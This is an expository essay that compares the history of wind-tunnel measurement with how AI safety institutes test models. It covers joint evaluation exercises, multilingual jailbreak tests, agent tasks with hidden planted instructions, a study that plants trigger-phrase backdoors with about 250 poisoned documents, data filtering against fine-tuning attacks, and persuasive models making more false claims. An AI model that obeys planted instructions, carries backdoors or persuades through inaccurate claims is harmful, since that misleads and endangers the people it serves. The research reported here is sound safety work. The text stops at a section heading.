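A thin steel disc, face-on to the wind, gave coefficients that matched those from several other laboratories. The air always breaks away at a disc's sharp edge, so results can differ little between tunnels. Two polished wooden spheres had much less drag than earlier investigators had found, which Reid suspected was due to turbulence and the supports. The results for steel cylinders were so erratic that Reid thought the cylinders were of little use for comparing tunnels.

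The wings gave a more encouraging result. Reid tested four wings with the same cross-section and spans from 45 to 90 centimetres, running each one upright and inverted so that errors from any misalignment between the balance and the wind would cancel out. At first the drag curves for the four sizes lay well apart. A tunnel's walls restrict the air that a wing pushes downwards, which lowers the measured drag, most of all for the largest wing. When Reid corrected for this effect with Ludwig Prandtl's formula, the curves moved closer together.

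### Turbulence

The air in a wind tunnel carries eddies from the propeller, the walls and anything else it passes through before reaching the model. Some tunnels have far more eddies than others, so two laboratories could test the same model at the same speed on the same support, but in air with different amounts of turbulence.

The effect is easiest to see on a sphere. In smooth air, the thin layer of air next to the surface is smooth too. It breaks away near the sphere's widest point and leaves a broad wake, which causes drag. Eddies can make this layer turbulent. A turbulent layer follows the surface farther round the back, so the wake is narrower and the drag is lower. An airship hull is long and slim, and most of its drag is friction, so turbulence raises the drag. On a wing at a steep angle, a turbulent layer stays attached longer, so the wing can produce more lift before it stalls.

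Hugh Dryden of NBS and his colleagues gave figures for these effects in a 1936 report, quoted in the Dryden Wind Tunnel's *History*. Differences in turbulence could change a sphere's drag by a factor of 4, an airship model's drag by a factor of 2, and a wing's maximum lift by a factor of 1.3. Even the smallest of these effects mattered to a designer. Lift grows with the square of speed, so a wing with 1.3 times the maximum lift can fly about 12 per cent slower before it stalls. A designer who used the lift figure from the wrong tunnel would misjudge the landing speed by about that much.

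Dryden's group used a hot wire because a Pitot tube responds too slowly to register rapid fluctuations. Moving air cools the wire, and the current needed to keep it at a constant temperature shows how the air speed is changing. By varying the distance between two wires, the group could also measure the size of the eddies. The eddy measurements helped explain why laboratories had struggled to rank their tunnels with balls of the kind Prandtl described. The effect of turbulence on a ball depended partly on how large the eddies were compared with the ball, so balls of different sizes gave different rankings.

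The group also learned to reduce turbulence by passing the air through fine wire screens, which leave only small eddies that soon die away. NBS completed a new low-turbulence tunnel in 1938. Ten years later the United States had four such tunnels, in which the fluctuations were between 0.01 and 0.1 per cent of the average speed. Laboratories had been trying to reconcile their results since the 1910s, so it took them more than twenty years to measure a cause of the disagreements and build a tunnel that largely removed it. NACA's verdict on the R.A.F. 15 trials had understated the effect of the tunnels. Technique may well explain the two bad results for that wing, but turbulence in the air stream greatly affected measurements of spheres, airships and maximum lift.

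Results still disagreed after wind tunnels improved. *A critical assessment of wind tunnel results for the NACA 0012 airfoil* (McCroskey, 1987) reviewed tests of one well-known wing section in more than 40 tunnels, assessed the likely sources of error in each, and marked the data that looked suspect. No single experiment had produced a complete set of reliable data, although one was better than the rest in many respects. Together, however, the results established the section's properties with reasonable confidence over a wide range of speeds, sizes and angles. McCroskey offered these combined values as a check on other tunnels and on computer programs that calculate airflow. Agreement among tunnels still could not prove that their results matched the behavior of an aircraft in flight.

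### The pilot exercise of November 2024

AI laboratories can share a test object more easily than aeronautical ones could, because every copy of an open-weight model is identical. In October and November 2024, CAISI, UK AISI and Singapore's institute all tested Llama-3.1 405B, a large open-weight model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes this pilot, to which other members contributed advice. The three institutes used public benchmarks:

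- GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems;
- SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage, so a model may be tempted to invent one;
- MMMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning in fourteen languages.

Good models already found the first two easy. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn about testing, not about Llama.

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to write out its reasoning before answering. CAISI and Singapore used the same eight examples, but CAISI's score was 96.4 per cent and Singapore's was 89.9. The institutes exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found two causes. Their programs extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they set different limits on how much the model could write. A model that solves a problem correctly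 still loses the mark if it runs out of space before stating the answer, or states it in a form the program does not recognise. After the institutes fixed this, Singapore's score rose to 96.2.

UK AISI measured a score of 94.8, 1.6 points below CAISI's. The two institutes reported margins of error of 0.5 and 0.6 points, about what one gets by treating GSM8K's 1,319 test questions as a sample of all such questions. That kind of error can't explain the gap if both institutes asked the same questions. UK AISI's use of different worked examples might explain it, since CAISI and Singapore used the same examples and their scores differed by only 0.2 points.

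It helped that GSM8K was easy. Llama was so good at these problems that a score of 90 per cent looked suspiciously low, much as a wrong result for a certified iron sample would stand out. On a harder benchmark, testers might have mistaken the same fault for a limit of the model.

The institutes followed the same broad strategy on SQuAD2.0 but deliberately wrote different prompts. The score is F1, which rises when an answer contains the right words and falls when it contains extra ones.

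| Institute | Worked examples | Reasoning before the answer | Instructions | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| CAISI | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The highest and lowest scores differ by more than 9 points, though the model and the questions were the same. CAISI changed two things at once and also spent extra time improving its prompts, so the table cannot show how much each contributed. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes suggested reporting the spread of scores across different prompts and agreeing on methods in advance. Only CAISI ran MMMLU, so no second laboratory checked its finding that Llama did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

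The pilot also used two testing programs, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Later work by outside researchers suggests that the choice of program can affect results even when the settings look identical. *SafetyRepro* (2026) tested one small model with Inspect and two other programs, using benchmarks of truthfulness, social bias and toxic language. Every run used no worked examples and a fixed random seed, and the model always chose the most probable next word. The programs still did not give equivalent results, and the researchers could not isolate the reason.

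*Every Eval Ever* (2026) found the cause of a similar discrepancy. It repeated published tests of three models on fourteen benchmarks and compared the scores question by question. On one benchmark, the original and the repeat had no questions in common, which an average score would not have revealed. Both had followed the same procedure for selecting questions. The paper traced the mismatch to data-processing software that had put the rows in a different order, so the procedure selected different questions.

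### Ten languages, February 2025

In part of the second exercise, led by Singapore, the institutes tested whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The models were Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, both open-weight, and the results label them only as Model A and Model B. The languages were Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

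The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking (bypassing a model's safeguards through prompts). Singapore chose the settings in preliminary experiments and then ran both models in all ten languages. A third model classified each answer as acceptable, meaning safe and relevant, or not. Staff from the institutes then judged the same answers using an annotation guide that Singapore had written, and their judgments overrode the model's classifications. Canada, France, Kenya and South Korea assessed their own languages in this way.

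On average, 85.1 per cent of Model A's answers and 73.7 per cent of Model B's were acceptable. Other languages usually scored slightly lower than English, and safeguards against jailbreaking were the weakest. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts. English scored lower than other languages on privacy, which surprised the participants.

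The judge model was the less reliable part of the test setup. It disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers, 15.0 per cent of the Telugu and 10.6 per cent of the Mandarin, but on 5 per cent or less in four of the ten languages. One prompt asked whether a lock of hair from a named man could be used for a DNA test. The model under test explained how, with some cautions about ethics and the law. The judge model accepted the answer because it was factual and included a warning, while the human annotator rejected it because the detail seemed to encourage the test. Vij and colleagues found that disagreements most often arose this way, with the judge model accepting an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful help.

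Differences between languages are harder to interpret, because the language, the translation and the annotators all changed together. A gap between Japanese and Korean might come from the model or from stricter annotators in Tokyo. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, but that figure is somewhat uncertain because most languages had few annotators and little cross-checking.

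Some prompts did not test the same thing in every country, whereas the wind tunnel trials used the same wing in every tunnel. Canadian staff judged the Cantonese answers by Canadian law, and one prompt in the copyright set concerned T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so a prompt meant to invite a copyright violation did not do so there.

Japan and Australia came closest to repeating Singapore's measurement. They ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts with the same settings but on slightly different computing arrangements, to see whether the difference affected the results. Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice, and considered the results consistent enough to use a single run per language for the headline figures.

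UK AISI led a smaller strand of the exercise, on cybersecurity. France contributed one of its own benchmarks, while Japan and South Korea translated others (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*).

### Agents, July 2025

The third exercise tested AI agents, whereas the earlier ones had tested models that answer questions. Its aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025). The nine participants were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led one on cybersecurity. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues,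 2026) reports on both strands.

For the first strand, Singapore tested two agents on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but a file or web page that the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to steal data or money. A third group was harmless but easy to handle carelessly, for instance because two possible email recipients had the same name. The tools were simulated so that nobody outside the test could be harmed.

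Depending on the language, Model A, the larger agent, passed between 33 and 57 per cent of the tasks, and Model B between 14 and 35 per cent. Two judge models did worse than the judge in the previous exercise, although differences in tasks and models rule out a strict comparison. One disagreed with the human annotators in 15 to 36 per cent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 per cent. The Canadian and French analyses differed even on a simple average, putting Model A's English pass rate at 57.1 and 60 per cent respectively.

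Canadian staff found a more serious problem in the Farsi results. An agent could pass a test either by refusing to steal a password or by trying and failing. On the sensitive-information tasks, Model B's pass rate was 8 points higher in Farsi than in English, but the transcripts suggested that it was less competent in Farsi, not more cautious. Its tools failed more often, so it could not finish the harmful work. The staff expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they improved at the language.

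In the cybersecurity strand, UK AISI, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, E and F, on 79 hacking puzzles from a benchmark called Intercode and 40 harder ones from Cybench. The three laboratories first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts at each task, a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes), the same two programming tools, and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Each laboratory then changed different settings.

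Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect, nor did removing one tool, because the agents usually found a way round the loss. Doubling the token limit produced almost no extra successes. But when the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 per cent, while Model F's barely changed. (The summary of findings has the two models the wrong way round.) Two other settings, which the baseline had not covered, prevented Model F but not Model E from choosing very unlikely words. Seah and colleagues suspect that this is why a higher temperature had less effect on Model F.

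They also found faults in the test itself. The instructions for one Intercode puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was really "encrypt.py", which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another puzzle both agents failed all ten times, and in the case that staff examined, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 13 per cent of Model E's failures and 40 per cent of Model F's. A more capable agent might have worked around them, but the scores probably understate what these two could do.

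This strand had three laboratories, two shared AI models and an agreed baseline, so it could have shown directly how well the laboratories agreed. But the statistical model that Seah and colleagues preferred has terms for the benchmark, task, AI model, temperature, token limit, tools and prompt, and none for the laboratory that did the run. It can estimate the effect of temperature, but it cannot show whether the EU AI Office would have got the same score as Australia.

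### What the Network agreed in February 2026

At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the institutes discussed what they had learned. Two months later they published eight points of agreement, which NIST called a preliminary consensus. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should decide a test's purpose before running it and describe their methods well enough for others to repeat it. Evaluators should say whether they want to measure a model's best or ordinary performance, and adjust the prompts and settings to suit. They should also check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, and estimate uncertainty. The remaining points were to report each evaluation separately, make the main findings clear to non-specialists, and take account of different languages and cultures.

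Members left five questions open:

- whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to harm;
- what to put first when money, staff and time are short;
- which details to publish and which to withhold;
- how flexible a standard report template should be;
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, and not only the model inside it.

Much of the agreed list follows from the exercises. Reading transcripts had exposed the scoring fault in the pilot, and the SQuAD2.0 scores had shown why evaluators need to say how hard they tried to get the best performance from a model. But the list is general. It gives no procedure for extracting answers, sets no figure for how closely two laboratories should agree, and does not commit any institute to repeating another's test.

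By the time the Network met again in Seoul in July 2026, it had finished its first guide for independent evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also reports that Singapore, Canada and France had written papers on three of the open questions: testing whole systems, sharing information and setting priorities. The guide, whose full title includes the words *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, excludes tests of agents, so later guidance will have to cover most of the lessons from the third exercise.

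### Which disagreements the laboratories resolved

The GSM8K result is the institutes' clearest success. They noticed a disagreement, found the cause, corrected it and saw the scores converge, all within about two months. Reid had done something similar with the effect of the tunnel walls, but aeronautical laboratories needed far longer to deal with turbulence. The AI institutes had an easier problem because they could send one another their code and complete transcripts, whereas Langley could not send NPL the airflow in its tunnel. The fault was also in ordinary software, so nobody had to invent an instrument to detect it.

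Wind tunnel laboratories were all trying to measure the forces on a wing in undisturbed air, so they could agree that a spindle's effect was an error and work to remove it. Evaluators have no such agreement about the right prompt. CAISI's 82.7 on SQuAD2.0 is a better estimate of what Llama could do with help, while UK AISI's 73.3 may be closer to what an ordinary user would have got. The consensus calls for evaluators to state which of these they want to measure. That makes the scores easier to interpret, but two laboratories that both want a model's best performance may still get different results.

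The institutes have measured how often judge models and people disagree and have described the usual reasons, but they have not eliminated the disagreement. In the second exercise they recommended testing judge models with different prompts and having people review borderline cases. In the third they used two judge models and kept the models' verdicts off the annotators' main worksheet to avoid influencing the annotators' own verdicts. These sensible precautions resemble the more careful technique that NACA credited with improving wind-tunnel results in the 1920s, but they don't yet provide a correction that another laboratory could apply to its own scores.

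Adan and colleagues reviewed the published record of all three exercises and found that only Singapore and the United Kingdom ran models in every one. Australia ran them in two, and the United States, Japan, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office in one each. They found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model, though both did substantial work on translation and analysis, and Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks. The United States took no part in the third exercise. Adan and colleagues caution that institutes may have had roles that were not recorded, and that some may have chosen to specialise. Their main concern is who controls evaluation, but the division of labour also weakens the exercises as comparisons, because when Singapore runs the model and Kenya reads the answers, a fault in Singapore's set-up affects both countries' results.

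The institutes have had only two years, while wind tunnel comparisons took decades, but they have not kept up the pace of their first nine months. Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published between July 2025 and October 2026, a period in which developers replaced their leading models several times. McCroskey could combine results from more than 40 tunnels because the shape of the wing section never changed. A downloaded copy of Llama-3.1 405B also stays the same, so other laboratories could add their own results for years.

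Reid published the dimensions of the tunnel and supports, along with tables of readings, so that a laboratory with a different result could look for the reason. The institutes have published varying amounts of detail about the AI exercises. Singapore put the datasets from the language exercise on a public website, and the agent exercise used a version of Cybench from code that CAISI had released. For the pilot, the institutes published their scores and a summary of their settings, but the published account does not include the code and transcripts that had led them to the fault.

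## Experiments that vary one design factor at a time

Testing the same wing in several laboratories shows whether their measurements agree, but designers learn nothing from it about wings of other shapes. To study the effects of design changes, the older laboratories used a method engineers call parameter variation. They built families of models that differed in one design variable, tested them all under the same conditions, and recorded the effect of that variable over a range.

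The results are curves and tables that a designer can look up. Someone who knows the drag of wings that are 9, 12 and 15 per cent thick can estimate the drag at 13 per cent without building the wing, and can judge how much a thicker, stronger wing would slow the aircraft. This works without a theory that explains the curve, but someone has to choose which variables to change, and then make and test a great many models.

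### Propellers at Stanford

Vincenti illustrated the method with William Durand and Everett Lesley's propeller research at Stanford University. A propeller blade works like a twisted wing that travels in a circle, so each part meets the air at a different speed and angle. Engineers could divide the blade into short strips, treat each strip as a piece of wing, and add up the forces. The calculation needed corrections for the angle of the air, the blade's proportions and speed, and interference between its parts. In *Comparison of model propeller tests with airfoil theory*, Durand and Lesley compared such calculations with their own measurements and called the state of these corrections "far from satisfactory".

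Designers couldn't wait for a better theory, because aircraft makers needed good propellers for the First World War. Durand and Lesley built a wind tunnel in the winter of 1916 to 1917, and Durand reported their first tests, on 48 models, in *Experimental Research on Air Propellers*. He had spread the models' shapes fairly evenly over the range a designer might consider. A motor turned each propeller in the air stream while instruments measured its thrust and the torque needed to turn it. They kept the wind at a roughly constant speed during a run, usually about 30 or 40 miles an hour, and varied the speed of rotation. A propeller's efficiency depends mainly on its shape and on how far it moves forward in each turn, so a few runs covered many combinations of aircraft speed and engine speed.

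By 1926 Durand and Lesley had tested 125 propellers, in families that differed in blade twist and other features of blade shape. NACA supported the work with a $4,000 contract. According to *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection* (Painter, 2023), aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue of data for many years, and it became even more useful once pilots could change the angle of the blades in flight.

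### From 27 wing sections to 78

Theory was more helpful with wings. By the mid-1920s engineers could calculate a wing section's lift and its moment (the tendency to pitch the nose up or down) fairly well, but not its drag or how much lift it would produce before it stalled. Munk and Miller measured these quantities for NACA in *Model Tests with a Systematic Series of 27 Wing Sections*.

Munk and Miller began with three symmetrical wing sections, which had the same outline stretched to different thicknesses. They then bent these along centre lines made by varying the height of two basic curves and combining them, which gave 27 sections. They chose curves for which theory predicted that the centre of pressure, the point where the lift effectively acts, would hardly move as the wing tilted. A section whose centre of pressure moves a lot can be a poor choice even if its drag is low, because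 the aircraft is harder to balance. Because the 27 sections were alike in this respect, Munk and Miller could fairly compare them on drag and maximum lift.

The experiments used NACA's variable-density wind tunnel, which was filled with compressed air. The models were about a tenth of full size and the air moved at about half the speed of flight, so at normal pressure the Reynolds number would have been about a twentieth of its full-scale value. Air at 20 atmospheres is about 20 times as dense, which raised the Reynolds number to roughly its full-scale value (1/10 × 1/2 × 20 = 1).

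Within this family, Munk and Miller recommended a slightly arched, slightly S-shaped centre line and a thickness of 8 to 12 per cent of the chord, the distance from the front edge of the wing to the back. Designers who wanted something else could use the tables, which gave lift, drag and moment for every section at about a dozen angles. Labels such as M6 did not indicate a section's shape.

The names of NACA's next large family of airfoils described their shapes. Jacobs, Ward and Pinkerton published the results in 1933 in *The Characteristics of 78 Related Airfoil Sections*. They started from two successful sections, the American Clark Y and the German Göttingen 398. When they straightened the centre lines and scaled both sections to the same thickness, the outlines nearly matched. They therefore used a similar thickness curve for the whole family and varied the camber (the greatest height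 of the centre line above the chord), the position of that highest point, and the thickness.

Four digits specify the wing section. The NACA 2412 has a maximum camber of 2 per cent of the chord, located 40 per cent of the way back from the front edge, and a thickness of 12 per cent of the chord. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *Airfoils* gives the example of a wing with a 10-foot chord, which has a maximum camber of 0.2 feet, 4 feet from the front edge, and is 1.2 feet thick.

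The designer could calculate the rest of the outline. The thickness formula is:

±y = (t/0.20)(0.29690√x − 0.12600x − 0.35160x² + 0.28430x³ − 0.10150x⁴)

Here x is the distance from the front edge, y is the distance from the centre line to either surface, and t is the maximum thickness, all as fractions of the chord. The wing is thickest at x = 0.3, where the long bracket equals 0.100. With t = 0.12, y is 0.060 at that point, or 0.6 feet on each side of the centre line for the 10-foot chord.

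A separate formula gives the height of the centre line, which is (m/p²)(2px − x²) in front of its highest point, where m is the camber and p its position. A similar curve covers the part behind. For the NACA 2412 at x = 0.3, the height is (0.02/0.16)(0.24 − 0.09), or about 0.019. On a 10-foot chord, this puts the upper surface about 0.79 feet above the chord line and the lower surface about 0.41 feet below it. A workshop could draw the whole wing this way from the four digits.

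Jacobs and colleagues used seven thicknesses from 6 to 25 per cent, cambers of 0, 2, 4 and 6 per cent, and six positions for the camber. These values define 133 sections, of which 7 are symmetrical. The laboratory tested 68 of the 133, along with ten others that had different centre lines or thickness curves. It first compared wings that differed only in thickness, then all the centre lines at a thickness of 12 per cent.

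The designer had graphs of lift, drag and moment for each section, and a table comparing the main figures for all of them. For example, an aircraft weighing 2,400 pounds with 180 square feet of wing needed a lift coefficient of about 0.36 to fly level at 120 miles an hour near sea level. The designer found 0.36 on the lift scale and read off the drag of each candidate. At 60 miles an hour the same aircraft needed four times the coefficient, about 1.45, so a designer who wanted to land at that speed without flaps could discard any section that stalled at a lower coefficient. The remaining sections still differed in thickness, and the designer could weigh the lighter structure of a thicker wing against its extra drag. Jacobs and colleagues expected their data to "eliminate much routine airfoil testing".

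### The variable that NACA had held constant

NACA extended the work for another decade. *Summary of Airfoil Data* (Abbott, von Doenhoff and Stivers, 1945) collected the results in a loose-leaf volume so that NACA could send holders new pages as more data arrived. NACA first issued it as a confidential report for wartime use.

According to the volume's short history of the airfoil families, the four-digit sections had higher maximum lift and lower drag than earlier ones. NACA then moved the camber much farther forward, which produced the five-digit sections. Some of these were good, but they lost their lift suddenly when they stalled.

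A larger reduction in drag came from changing the thickness curve, which the 1933 family had mostly held constant. NACA's researchers compared the drag of wings at low lift with the friction on flat plates and realised that nearly all the drag was friction. To reduce it, they had to keep the air next to the surface flowing smoothly over more of the wing, which required an outline with the thickest part farther back. Several attempts failed because the available theory was inaccurate near the front edge, and NACA abandoned whole families before it arrived at the 6-series.

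The 6-series airfoils had much lower drag at high speed, but only if their surface was smooth enough. Abbott and colleagues concluded that surface condition affected lift and drag at least as much as the shape of the section. Jacobs and colleagues could not have learned this from their 78 metal models, because they had made them all in the same way. Parameter variation can find the best value of a variable only if somebody has thought to vary it, and a designer who reads the charts may not notice that a variable was never tested.

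### Poisoned training data

Parameter variation is expensive in AI because each data point may require training a new model. UK AISI has still worked with outside partners on several such studies, starting with how models learn from tampered text.

Developers take much of their training text from the public web, where anyone can publish. An attacker could plant documents that give a model a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are likely to miss it because they don't include the phrase. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the training text. If so, larger models would be safer, because they train on more text and the attacker would have to plant proportionately more documents.

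Souly, Rando and colleagues tested that assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). UK AISI carried out the study with the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, and gave each about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a ratio that earlier work had found efficient. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into this text. The fairly harmless backdoor made the model produce gibberish after the trigger.

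The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents and failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training text but only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's. If the percentage had determined whether the backdoor worked, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

Model size and the amount of training text rose together in this series, so it could not separate their effects. The researchers also trained the two smaller models on half and on twice the usual amount of text, and again the number of poisoned documents determined the outcome. They trained every combination three times from different random starting points, for a total of 72 models.

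The researchers found the same pattern with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German. The pattern also appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the English-to-German backdoor, at a rate that varied for reasons they could not determine.

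Developers should therefore not rely on the volume of clean text for protection. Even if only one document in a million is poisoned, a training set of 300 million documents contains 300 poisoned ones, more than the number that worked here. Developers need to set limits on poisoned documents as counts rather than proportions, and to put more effort into searching for them and testing the finished model.

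It is less clear how far the result extends. The number of documents needed hardly changed between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, but Llama-3.1 405B, the model in the institutes' pilot exercise, is about 31 times as large as the biggest model in this study. Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of behaviours. They also did not check whether backdoors planted during initial training survive the safety training that normally follows, which matters a good deal for estimating the danger of a real attack.

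### Filtering the training data

A model can also learn something dangerous from text that nobody has tampered with. Developers usually respond by teaching the finished model to refuse certain requests. This method is weak for open-weight models, because anyone who downloads one can fine-tune it until it stops refusing. Attackers have consistently undone existing safeguards within several hundred training steps.

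In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) instead removed material related to dangerous biology before training. UK AISI worked on the study with EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. The researchers trained several models from scratch with the same architecture, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens of training. One was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, a program searched for documents containing at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology.

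The strict filter removed every document the program flagged, about 8 per cent of those in the main stage of training and 9 per cent in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a small language model checked the documents flagged in the final stage and the filter kept those classified as harmless, so it removed about 5 per cent in that stage. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

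To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used published biology questions that stand in for more dangerous knowledge. A model could score 46 per cent on the original multiple-choice test by always picking the longest answer, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, while their scores for general knowledge and common sense were similar to the unfiltered model's.

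The filtered models also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training withstood. Circuit breaking, the main alternative, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly lost its effect when the researchers fine-tuned the model on harmless encyclopedia articles, but filtering did not.

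A filtered model could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt. Circuit breaking helped with this, and combining the two methods protected better than either alone, but no combination protected the model when the researchers both fine-tuned it and supplied the information. They also tried adding documents with false biology to the training text, which did not help and in many cases raised the filtered models' scores. Another developer with the same idea could learn from that failure before paying for the experiment.

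The study tested three levels of filtering at one model size, so a developer can compare those levels but can't plot a curve from them. It doesn't show how much less text a filter could remove and still have the same effect, or whether a far larger model would infer the missing biology from the harmless science that remained.

### What makes a model persuasive

UK AISI and several universities varied more factors in a study of political persuasion, later published in *Science*. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, had a conversation of two to ten turns in which the model argued for a set position, and then rated the statement again. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control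 group that had no persuasive conversation.

To isolate the effect of size, researchers gave the same chat training to open models with between half a billion and 405 billion parameters. They could not do this with commercial models, whose makers had trained them in different and undisclosed ways. But they could compare two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that were probably the same size, and they could add their own training and prompts.

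| Change | Effect on persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the initial training, with the same chat training | +1.8 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 |
| A second model to choose the most persuasive of several replies, open models | +2.3 |
| The same, commercial models | +0.6 |
| Fine-tuning on earlier conversations that had worked | +0.3, possibly chance |
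| A prompt to use facts and evidence, instead of a basic prompt to persuade | +2.3 |
| Information about the participant | +0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each person had one of the smallest effects, although many people had feared it would be the main way AI persuaded. How a developer trained and prompted the model often mattered more than a tenfold increase in computing. The researchers also tested the two kinds of persuasion training together, which a strict one-at-a-time experiment could not do, and found no sign that the combination worked better than the separate results suggested.

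The most persuasive models made more factual claims per conversation, and these claims were less often true. When the prompt told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 per cent of its claims were accurate, against 78 per cent with other prompts. Making false claims doesn't seem to have increased persuasion in itself, since a Llama model that the researchers told to make up information was no more convincing than one they told to use facts. A developer who trains a chatbot to persuade should therefore expect it to become less truthful, and should measure both persuasiveness and accuracy, much as a wing designer measures both lift and drag.

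The participants were paid volunteers, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have such long, dense political conversations. About 40 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect on participants' views remained a month later.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed up the finding about quantities of information by comparing AI models with human persuaders, including champion debaters, in typed conversations. The debaters averaged 54 words and about 95 seconds per reply, while the models averaged 294 words and replied almost at once. In one experiment, the researchers limited the AI's replies to about 51 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds. Its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 percentage points, which eliminated its lead over debaters who had trained against it.

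This result is useful to anyone who wants to make a chatbot less persuasive. But the researchers changed the length and speed of its answers together, so a developer can't tell which one mattered. Users would probably accept short answers much more readily than a wait of a minute and a half.

### How much the AI studies cover, and who could repeat them

These four studies count as design data because each changed something a developer controls and measured the effect. For its 1933 wing family, NACA tested about half of the possible combinations of three variables in one tunnel with one set of measurements, so a designer could compare any two wings directly. Because the AI studies used different models and measured different things, a developer can't yet look up how a data filter performs at 600 million parameters, or whether it makes a model easier to poison.

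The studies also cover only a few of the choices developers make, namely size, training text, further training, prompts and reply length. They don't vary how long a model reasons before it answers, which tools it can use, or what kind of monitor watches it. Laboratories changed an agent's tools in the joint exercise of July 2025, but only with finished models.

Commercial secrecy adds a difficulty that NACA did not have. Jacobs and colleagues knew the exact shape of every wing because they had made them all. Hackenburg and colleagues found that one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than another, but they could not say what caused the difference. OpenAI knew what it had changed, but other developers did not, so they could not copy the change or avoid it.

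The poisoning study would be the hardest to repeat. Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so each of the largest models needed about 470 times as much as the smallest. A university might be able to train the smaller models, but it would also have to write its own software and prepare its own data, because Souly and colleagues withheld theirs to avoid helping attackers.

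The 2025 persuasion study has public code and replication materials, so the main expense of repeating it would be paying participants. A smaller group could repeat one comparison, such as a prompt that asks for facts against a basic prompt, with a few thousand people, though it might no longer have access to the commercial models used in the study.

*Deep Ignorance* is the easiest of these experiments to build on because O'Brien and colleagues released their models, data and code. Others can test a new attack or defence on matched filtered and unfiltered models without training their own. Each of the original fine-tuning tests took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, so many university laboratories could run similar ones.

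In this respect it is more open than some of NACA's work. Few laboratories in 1933 had a wind tunnel that ran at 20 atmospheres, so few people who doubted NACA's figures could repeat the tests. Durand and Lesley's tunnel was easier to copy. Durand published drawings of it, and it consisted largely of varnished cotton sheeting on a wooden frame, with a 20-horsepower motor to drive the fan.

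## Tests of particular products

The AI institutes spend a small share of their effort on controlled experiments and most of it testing particular models. They test a model because a developer is about to release it or a government wants to know what it can do. NACA's Langley laboratory likewise spent the years around the Second World War testing one military aircraft after another for the army and navy. Each test answered a question about one aircraft, but designers of other aircraft eventually learned a good deal from the tests.

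### The drag clean-up tests

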